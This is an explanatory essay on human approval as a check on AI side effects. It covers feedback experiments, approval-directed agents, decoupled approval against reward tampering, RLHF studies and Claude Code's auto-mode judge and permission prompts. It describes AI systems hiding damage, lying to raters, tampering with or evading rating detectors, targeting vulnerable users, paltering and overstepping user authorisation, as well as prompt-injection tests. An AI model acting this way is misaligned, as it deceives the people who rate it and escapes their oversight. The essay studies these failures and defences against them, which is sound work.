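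People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

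The researchers had scripted everything the dogs did. Each dog made two trips in its usual manner, and then every dog took the alright route on the third. The feedback on the first step of that trip was therefore feedback on the same action in the same place:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

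People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The difference between the bad dogs and each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the alright and good dogs was not. Individual responses varied a lot, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points.

MacGlashan and colleagues think people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

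A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is how well the agent will do if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is how well it will do if it behaves as usual from s onward. Suppose a gardener thinks a delivery robot's route is worth 2 if it goes through the flower bed, 6 along the bed's edge and 9 around the garden. If the robot usually drives through the flowers, taking the edge earns Q − V = 6 − 2 = 4. Once the robot has learned to go around the garden, taking the edge earns 6 − 9 = −3. Going around earns 9 − 9 = 0, so the gardener stops praising the robot for it.

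Verdicts that vary with the robot's performance blur a learned boundary. If half the gardener's verdicts on the edge are rejections from the robot's bad days and half are approvals from its good ones, a system that gives approved actions a penalty of 0 and rejected ones 10 will learn a penalty of about 5, which matches neither judgement and would change if the robot had asked at different times. Asking about randomly chosen actions, as Saisubramanian's agent does, should reduce the problem because the person isn't watching the agent improve, but the person also loses the context.

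In the experiment, the "alright" route never touched the green squares, so people were punishing the dog for being slow, not for doing damage. A robot that treated those verdicts as evidence about side effects would wrongly conclude that the detour was harmful. Designers could avoid some of this by asking separately whether an action was efficient and whether it damaged anything.

Some learning methods make matters worse because approving the right action can lead the agent to abandon it. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER, the early approval-based system, to teach a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many quick rewards for staying near the ball, which added up to a large number. When they later showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still and they rewarded it once. The robot then moved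 forward, because TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying.

Their own method, COACH, treats feedback as judging whether an action is better or worse than the agent's current behaviour, so any reward makes the action more likely. One of the researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, including two that TAMER failed to learn. Relative feedback suits people who teach by gradual improvement, but it doesn't tell an agent what is acceptable. A gardener who praises the robot for moving to the edge of the flower bed may still want it off the flowers altogether.

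Verdicts can vary for other reasons. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating all feedback as interchangeable, since it may concern an action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of the help a person wants. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* changed their criteria for what counted as correct. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a possible tendency to give a cuter robot more positive feedback, though the evidence is thin.

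### Whose approval counts

In the driving example, the user decides how much splashing of pedestrians to tolerate, although the pedestrians are the ones who get wet. An agent that predicts its overseer's approval perfectly will still splash them if the overseer doesn't care.

Surveys of users don't show what bystanders would accept. In Saisubramanian's survey on robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, respondents were willing to tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible. They were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking out safe areas or rearranging the surroundings. But the side effects in that survey mainly affect the person who chose to use the machine, so the results don't show whether people would be more or less tolerant of side effects on someone else.

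*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that tries to leave other agents, including people and animals, able to reach their own goals, without asking for anyone's approval. AUP instead preserves what the agent itself could achieve. For example, a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still use it later, but shorter people can't.

The planner needs a list of goals that others might have, with a weight for each. It scores a plan by adding up the weights of the goals that were achievable before the plan but not after it:

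score = Σ w(goal, agent) × [1 if that agent can no longer reach the goal, otherwise 0]

A lower score is better. To calculate it, the planner works out the state its plan would leave behind and lets each of the others try to reach their own goal from there, resetting to that state before each attempt. The weights can represent how important each goal is or how likely someone is to pursue it.

In the robot truck example, a beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash in a fountain. If each goal has a weight of 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3 because the oil blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up three patches of oil on its way, and the best plan uses this to keep the tree and the fountain within reach, which scores 1. The raccoon still has to take a different route to the fountain, so Klassen and colleagues also define a stricter score that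 counts disrupted plans as well as lost goals, and this gives the cleaning plan a 2.

In tests on 12 problems, ordinary planning made at least one goal unreachable in five, three of which were versions of the same problem. The goal-preserving planner prevented this completely in four of the five and reduced the number of unreachable goals from three to one in the other, the truck problem. A planner that changed as few facts as possible did worse. In one problem, it cut the number of changed facts from six to two but made unreachable a goal that ordinary planning had left reachable. Preserving goals took more computing time, increasing it from half a second to 38 seconds in the truck problem.

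The method protects people the overseer has forgotten, as long as someone has listed their goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that preserving the listed goals could disrupt goals nobody considered. They also assume that other people act only after the agent has finished, and that the agent's description of the world is detailed enough to show, for example, whether a vase is broken.

Bystanders also care about more than whether they can still reach their goals. A splashed pedestrian can still walk home, so the planner would count the splash as a side effect only if staying dry were a listed goal. And if a burglar's ability to get into a house were listed with the same weight as the owner's, the planner would preserve both equally. Approval handles both cases better, as long as it comes from the right people. The car's designers could ask pedestrians how they feel about being splashed and use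 their answers to set the weights or a separate penalty, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is in the car.

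## When the agent can influence the approval it receives

Asking pedestrians what they will tolerate helps only if the agent can't influence their answers. An agent that learns from approval learns to do whatever produces it. Avoiding unwelcome side effects is one way to get approval, but other ways are often easier.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box past a vase, and its owner enters a rating from 0 to 1 on a tablet after each job. The straight path is quicker but breaks the vase:

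| What the robot does | Rating a fully informed owner would give | Rating the robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Goes around the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaks the vase and leaves the pieces | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Breaks the vase and hides the pieces | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Breaks the vase and persuades the owner that it was already cracked | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Breaks the vase and changes the number on the tablet | 0 | 1 |

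Training uses only the robot's ratings, so training favours all three tricks over the detour. Hiding the pieces and lying about the crack both earn high ratings because the owner also rewards the robot's speed. An AUP agent may conceal damage to avoid a penalty, but this robot earns higher ratings by concealing damage than by causing none.

Changing the number on the tablet is feedback tampering, which means altering the approval signal instead of doing what would earn approval. Persuasion can come close to tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to make the user's preferences easier to satisfy, or to make the user more inclined to give high ratings. Even if the user then answered every question truthfully, the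 ratings would no longer reflect what they originally wanted.

### Christiano's worry about maximising approval

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, chooses actions based on the ratings it expects from its overseer, Hugh. *In defense of maximization* considers a version in which Hugh reviews a small fraction of the proposed actions before Arthur carries them out. Arthur doesn't know which ones Hugh will review, so it chooses each action as if Hugh might review it.

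This prevents some of the robot's tricks. If Arthur proposed to break the vase and hide the pieces, Hugh would read the proposal and reject it. Changing the number on the tablet afterwards would come too late to affect his verdict.

But Christiano points out that people value approval only as a proxy for good consequences, and the two are most likely to diverge at the extremes. Hugh may give the highest rating to an action he misunderstands, because he expects impossibly good results from it. The most persuasive argument may be one that exploits his weaknesses rather than an honest one. In the most extreme example, just viewing the proposal compromises Hugh's computer and gives Arthur control of the approval signal. Christiano writes that it would be unfortunate to build a system that actively looks for such actions, but "that's exactly what an approval-maximizer does!"

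He gives four reasons why this may not be fatal. First, Hugh rates actions, not outcomes, so Arthur can gain only from how a proposal looks to Hugh. Second, other AI systems as capable as Arthur can help Hugh during the review, for example by arguing for a rival proposal while Hugh moderates. Third, somewhat weaker systems can look for flaws in the review process beforehand, which matters most for flaws that would do irreversible damage the first time Arthur exploited them.

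Christiano's fourth reason is that Hugh's approval could also govern Arthur's internal reasoning. Suppose Arthur is working out how to move the box. Its next step could be to measure the gap beside the vase, or to look for a description of the straight path that Hugh would misread. Looking for that description might lead to a higher rating, but Hugh wouldn't approve of that search. If Arthur chooses each step of its reasoning by Hugh's approval of that step, it measures the gap and never finds the misleading description.

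This is a better defence than asking Hugh to spot every misleading proposal, because he only has to object to the agent's search for one. But he has to recognise that search before he can object to it, and the steps in a neural network's calculations aren't labelled with their purpose.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compares two ways to organise a system's internal decisions. Every decision can serve the rating of the final action, or each can have its own standard, which reflects what Hugh would think of that decision. Christiano prefers separate standards, but warns that if they are too crude, the system may in effect go back to serving the final rating. Standard neural network training carries this risk because it adjusts every internal part according to its effect on the final score. If misleading Hugh raises the score, training strengthens the parts of the network that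 mislead him.

Christiano doesn't think serving the final rating would be especially dangerous either. He argues that mistakes in the agent's internal reasoning can't easily lead to bad actions, because bad actions will get bad ratings. This is reasonable if Arthur reasons badly and Hugh rates well, but it doesn't help when the mistake is in Hugh's rating.

Arthur can also exploit Hugh's mistakes without looking for them. Suppose Hugh mistakenly rates one plan in 1,000 above every honest plan. If Arthur comes up with ten plans and picks the one with the highest rating, there is about a 1% chance that he picks an overrated plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is about 63%. Hugh could approve of Arthur considering only a few plans, but this would make Arthur less useful on hard problems.

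The chain of approval has to stop somewhere, because Arthur can't consult Hugh's opinion about how to consult Hugh's opinion. Christiano suggests it could stop at simple routines that are weaker than Hugh, where exploitation is a smaller and more familiar problem. He concludes that the biggest open question is whether approval can plausibly organise an AI system's internal behaviour at all. The reply therefore describes a property that would make approval-directed agents much safer, but doesn't explain how to train an agent that has it.

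Steven Byrnes's imagined overseer would also give an agent a reason to reject plans to manipulate the real overseer, but the imagined overseer could still misunderstand a plan. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (IDA is Christiano's later training approach), Byrnes accepts that imagined disapproval is only one consideration, so an agent might still carry out a deception if it had strong enough reasons.

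### Asking about a different action

Decoupled approval, the method that Uesato and colleagues designed at DeepMind, doesn't require anyone to inspect the agent's reasoning. They start from an arrangement in which the agent describes each action to a person, who rates it before the agent acts. The action can't affect its own rating because the rating already exists. But this arrangement is impractical, since somebody would have to be available before every step.

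Decoupled approval gets a similar result by separating the action that the agent takes from the action that the person rates. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action, a, to carry out, and separately draws an action, k, to ask about. Both come from its current policy, which gives the probability of each action in the present state.
2. It carries out a and receives a rating for k. If a interfered with the ratings, the rating for k may be wrong.
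3. It uses that rating to change how likely it is to choose k in future.

In the main version, the agent changes its policy by

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ is the adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the size of the adjustment, and d is the rating as the agent receives it. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely in state s. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of one action lowers the others. On average, actions with above-average ratings become more likely and the rest less likely.

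Suppose a robot can either work honestly, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the tablet, which deserves 0. Tampering changes any rating that arrives during that step to 10. In ordinary training, the robot receives a rating for the action it has just taken, so it learns to tamper, because tampering earns 10 and honest work earns 1.

Now suppose the robot uses decoupled approval and currently tampers 20% of the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 20% chance that the tablet reads 10 and an 80% chance that the rating is correct:

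honest work: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8

tampering: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0

High readings are now as likely when the robot asks about honest work as when it asks about tampering, so they no longer favour tampering. Honest work now has the higher average, so the robot learns to tamper less.

The formal guarantee covers a slightly different kind of corruption, in which tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If it adds 10, the averages are 3.0 for honest work and 2.0 for tampering. The difference is 1, the same as between the correct ratings, however often the robot tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average adjustment is then exactly what it would be without corruption. If tampering overwrites the ratings instead, the corrupted ratings carry no information. A robot that tampered 99% of the time would see an average difference of only 0.01, and one that always tampered would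 learn nothing.

The method can fail if the corruption favours particular answers. Suppose tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering but not to ratings of honest work. At a tampering rate of 20%, tampering now averages 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, while honest work averages 1. The robot therefore tampers more, which raises tampering's average further. If the rate had started below 10%, honest work would have had the higher average and tampering would have died out. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 0.1%.

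Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method could still work if the agent seldom chooses these actions, as in the example where it does so less than 10% of the time, but they leave a rigorous answer to future work.

This limitation is serious for side effects. If a robot puts its owner in a generous mood, all its ratings may rise by about the same amount, and decoupled approval removes the benefit. But if it persuades the owner that the straight path doesn't harm the vase, only that path's rating rises. Concealing a particular kind of damage and arguing for a particular plan both tend to raise some ratings and not others.

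Decoupled approval also makes the owner's job harder, because they have to rate actions that the robot didn't take and so can't check whether the vase broke. The proof assumes that the owner knows the environment well enough to rate these actions accurately, taking their long-term consequences into account.

### Apples and movable ratings

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent can physically interfere with its own ratings. REALab stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the rating it receives. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door. Collecting the large apple behind the door earns 10 points and ends the game.

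The researchers counted a game as tampering if the received value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards, and it made no attempt to penalise tampering. Two versions of decoupled approval took part. One adjusts the policy directly, as in the formula above, and the other uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the best:

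| Agent | Games with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, direct policy adjustment | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, direct policy adjustment | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with ratings the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

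The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent had the same rate.

But much of the improvement came without decoupling. The agents that used ordinary approval considered only the immediate rating of each action, as in MONA, and this alone reduced tampering from 78% to 26% or less. They had no reason to look for the blocks, so they collected apples as intended. When they came across a block on the way, though, they threw it to get a high rating and then went back to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering.

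In a second task, Uesato and colleagues used an approver that had learned to penalise tampering. Every approval agent, with or without decoupling, tampered in only 1% to 3% of games. An overseer who recognises tampering may therefore be enough in some settings, but relying on one is risky because an agent can learn to evade detection. In the main task, the tampering detector ended 98% of the games of a tampering agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of games.

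The Q-learning version needed a correction. When the agent's current policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Ratings of tampering then tend to arrive when ratings are corrupted, even though the action taken and the action asked about are drawn independently at each step. The correction gives more weight to ratings of actions that the agent rarely asks about. In a simple test with true ratings of 1 and 0 and a corruption of 10, the corrected version favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 of 100 without the correction.

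These results are good evidence that decoupling can remove an incentive to tamper, even in a setting that doesn't fully meet the assumption in the proof. They are weaker evidence about human approval, because no person rated anything and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise. The researchers also didn't measure side effects. They counted moving a block, a change nobody asked for, only when it altered a rating, and the world contained nothing like a vase for the agent to break.

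### What language models learn from approval

The evidence from language models concerns approval in general, because the raters judge written answers or programs, not changes to the world. Most of these models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well on those predictions.

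In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up that people give a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. This is hard to catch by sampling, because a reviewer who checked conversations with 50 random users would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

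In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer or a program was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong work (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% for questions about long stories and 18.3% for programming.

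The second study now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

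Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. After they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the other changes also affected whether it learned to mislead.

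The critique by Chandna and colleagues covers only one of the settings that Wen and colleagues studied, and it doesn't repeat the tests with people. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but they didn't retrain a model on that task. They report that Wen defended the story's absence by pointing out that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

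Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF, where paid annotators give the feedback. Still, many judgements about side effects resemble the experiment's flawed setup. An owner who can't tell whether a robot refilled a bucket with the original water is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story.

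Later research suggests that approval training can also encourage subtler ways of misleading people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering would be especially useful for hiding side effects. For example, a robot that broke a vase and swept up the pieces could truthfully report that "the box is in place and the floor is clear".

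Training with human feedback doesn't make every kind of misleading behaviour worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to give consistent answers. This raised sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) by 19.8% in the base version but left it almost unchanged in the version that had already gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. The paper attributes this difference to RLHF. The evidence is indirect because it shows how each version responded to further training, not whether RLHF had made the model more or less sycophantic beforehand.

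Approval can also be unreliable in ways that neither the rater nor the developer notices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) asked people to choose between texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Fifteen language models acting as judges missed almost none of the swaps while their earlier reasoning was still in view, but missed more than half when Wu removed it.

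Wu also tested using a reward model trained on corrupted preferences to pick the best of several answers. With half of the preferences corrupted, its picks were no better than random ones. This is expected if corrupting a preference means reversing it, since reversing half of them at random leaves no information about which answer is better. But the reward model's own scores kept rising, so developers who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

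## Asking for permission before consequential actions

Companies that sell AI agents often use approval in a simpler way, by having the agent ask before it acts. The agent can take some actions freely, needs the user's approval for others, and is never allowed to take a few. Asking first works only if the user pays attention, and someone has to decide which actions are worth asking about.

### From a proposed action to a decision

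Anthropic has described this process in detail for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, the judge, replaces most of the prompts to the user. Anthropic gives each proposed action the following route:

1. Claude Code compares the action with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, and with permissions the user has already granted. If the action matches, it runs at once.
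2. The agent can also create and edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review those changes later.
3. Everything else goes to the judge, including most other commands, web requests and work the agent wants to hand to another agent.
4. The judge compares the action with a list of rules for blocking, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user has asked for.
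5. If the judge allows the action, it runs. If not, the agent receives the reason and either finds a safer way or asks the user.

In an example from Anthropic's log of real incidents, a user types "cancel my job" on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. The agent looks up the running jobs, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The judge should block the deletion because the user never named that job, and it may belong to someone else. If the agent then asks and the user names the same job, the user has authorized the deletion.

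Anthropic tells the judge to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who types "can we fix this?" hasn't told the agent to fix anything. Anthropic also tried giving the judge the agent's actions without the user's messages. This version missed fewer dangerous actions than any other, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because a command to delete a job looks the same whether or not the user wants it deleted.

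Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the judge so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the judge did worse on cases where the agent had gone too far. This is some evidence against Christiano's suggestion that agents should submit a report with each action, at least if the overseer can't check the report. But removing the explanations and results also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to delete a job the user never mentioned, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

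Delegation can also make an action look authorised when it isn't. If an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so the second agent's actions seem to have the user's consent. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still clear that the first agent came up with it, and reviews the second agent's actions after it finishes.

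### Decisions made before anyone asks

Users can object only to the actions they hear about, so whoever decides what needs a prompt has already drawn part of the line. In auto mode, much of it is in place before the user types anything:

| Proposed action | What happens | Who decided this in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search files | It runs | Anthropic |
| Edit a file in the project | It runs | Anthropic |
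| Run a specific tool the user has pre-approved | It runs | The user |
| Delete cloud storage in bulk, disable logging or change a shared resource | The judge blocks it unless an exception applies or the user has authorised it | Anthropic, but users can change the rules |
| Send secrets to an outside service | The judge blocks it even if the user asks | Anthropic, and organisations can add similar rules |

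A user who really wants to send a secret somewhere has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Some of these choices involve value judgments. Edits inside the project are allowed automatically because users can review them, but that reason holds only if users do review them. The judge also needs a list of trusted destinations. By default, the list contains only the repository (the store of code) in which the user is working, and a company can add its own servers. Sending code to a public repository may leak it, even when sending it to a private one would be routine, so Anthropic later had the judge check whether the destination is public.

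The rules also cover people who are never asked for permission. When one person's agent tries to delete another person's job, the owner has no chance to object, so Anthropic's default rule against changing jobs the agent didn't create takes the place of that objection. Under this rule, the overseer whose approval counts is Anthropic rather than the user, unless the user changes the rule.

### What users do with the prompts

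Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands that even a careful person would approve, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows they can refuse. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than harmful.

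An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The testers worked on a coding task without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. Partway through, one of the prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

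Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while the judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which is consistent with fatigue, while the judge's rate stayed the same.

The testers rejected only 6 commands that the judge allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and 110 would still have run.

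The comparison probably favours the judge somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic commissioned the study before replacing the prompts. But real users would have to be much more careful than the testers to close a gap of 75 percentage points. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, so it is weaker evidence about the cases the judge got wrong in Anthropic's earlier tests, where the danger was obvious but it was unclear whether the user had consented.

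Many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were practically as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. About 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

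A person who clicks "don't ask again" may approve actions they didn't have in mind. For example, a user who lets the agent run Python programs may be thinking of a script that sorts a spreadsheet, but the same permission allows the agent to run, without asking, a script that deletes the spreadsheet. Auto mode ignores rules this broad while it is on, so the commands they would have allowed still go to the judge.

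### What automated reviewers let through

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the judge missed 17% of the real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the judge as a big improvement for people who have turned off the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that such careful users are rare.

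Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so it can't show how common such harm is overall.

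Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test agents against hidden instructions planted in material they read. Against Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running the GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when nothing reviewed its actions and 5.83% when an automated reviewer did, so the reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so this result is almost no evidence of how well auto mode's judge works.

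Anthropic has become more confident in auto mode over time. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the judge might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Anthropic later made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans, then announced the same change for most Claude apps in October 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

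### Schulman's proposal

A prompt that people approve without reading gives them very little control. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a much more demanding kind of permission. He considered a future in which AI systems do what their developers intend and outperform people at practically every job. Companies would then have strong reasons to let AI systems make their decisions, since the systems would work faster and be easier to manage than people. Militaries and governments might do the same.

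Schulman suggested limiting AI systems' autonomy by requiring them to ask a person for permission before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "Okay". The system might have to teach them the background first, and perhaps quiz them on it. Schulman called this limit a leash, but noted that the name is slightly misleading because the model itself would enforce it.

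A quiz would probably have caught many of the testers who approved a dangerous command, but it would take time. Answering 100 prompts takes a little over eight minutes at five seconds each, and more than eight hours at five minutes each. Schulman's plan is therefore practical only if the system asks rarely, which depends largely on what counts as consequential. His examples were a transaction above a certain value and a decision that significantly affects someone, such as firing them. A value limit is easy to apply, but deciding whether an action significantly affects someone requires the sort of knowledge that a prompt is supposed to obtain. A robot that doesn't realise the late husband's bathwater matters to anyone won't ask the widow about it or teach her the costs and benefits.

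The person's understanding would also come largely from the system requesting permission. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its judge because they might mislead it, whereas Schulman's approver would depend on them. A quiz can show that the approver understood an explanation, but not that the explanation left out nothing important, so the approver could pass and still approve a harmful plan. Someone other than the system would have to check for omissions.

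Schulman presented the idea as preliminary and "deeply flawed in its own ways". He expected a lot of pressure to drop it because it would slow things down. The spread of "don't ask again" rules among programmers suggests he was right, even though their prompts take only seconds. He considered the most serious flaw to be that once regulators can decide which actions need a person's approval, every profession has a reason to lobby for its own work to be included. He pointed to the New York subway, where a union successfully lobbied to keep conductors on the trains. A permission rule could end up protecting jobs while people lose many of the benefits of AI.

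He also saw an immediate use for the idea. An assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to another website offers some protection against phishing, and building one would give developers some practice at creating such limits.

### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. In September 2025, OpenAI added two sections to its *Model Spec* (2025), one on the scope of an agent's autonomy and one on side effects. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to either section.

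OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. For example, if a user asks for a business trip to London, the model proposes flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations before it books anything. The user can then approve the whole trip at once. OpenAI prefers this to many small confirmations, which it warns could teach people to confirm everything automatically.

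The model must stay within the agreed scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. If it needs a wider scope, it must ask for one. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the model stops until it has a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must stay within the same scope. Some activities, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, need explicit authorisation.

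Within the scope, OpenAI asks the model to keep side effects small and reversible, including effects on people other than the user. Side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and expanding access to data. If a user asks the model to delete six months of promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. It should also list the newsletters it plans to cancel before it unsubscribes. The user asked for the deletion but may not have foreseen which emails it would remove.

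Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Claude should find the most plausible interpretation of what its "principals" want, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Its principals are those on whose behalf it acts, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Anthropic's models, and their users. If Claude is asked to fix one bug and notices another, it should mention the second but not necessarily fix it. It should strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour. If it has doubts about a task, it should raise them or decline, ideally before it starts, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never beginning. Doing nothing is often the baseline for a safe action, but it can be harmful once a task is under way, which Anthropic compares to a surgeon stopping partway through an operation.

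Anthropic also sets a few limits that no approval can lift, such as a ban on helping with a biological weapons attack. OpenAI has similar rules that neither users nor developers can override. Outside those limits, the two companies differ. OpenAI wants much of the boundary recorded before the work begins, which makes it easier for other software to enforce and for people to audit. Anthropic accepts some loss of predictability because fixed rules often don't cover new situations.

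The contrast is less sharp in practice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's judge for Claude Code is stricter than the constitution because, once a blocking rule applies, it treats whatever the user hasn't authorised as forbidden. That makes sense for a reviewer that sees little context and has to decide quickly.

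### What people said and what they would say

Actual approval is approval a person has given, while hypothetical approval is what they would give if asked. With hypothetical approval, it usually matters whether the person would understand the question. A permission prompt collects actual approval, but Christiano's proposal to predict objections relies entirely on hypothetical approval.

People's permission doesn't always match what they would want. Most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command that they would presumably have refused if they had read it properly. Conversely, a user might be delighted that an agent noticed their files had no backup and made one without permission. OpenAI's rule on scope requires the agent to ask first if backups are outside the agreed task. Asking takes a little of the user's time, but it keeps the agent from acting on its guesses about what people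 would like, some of which will be wrong.

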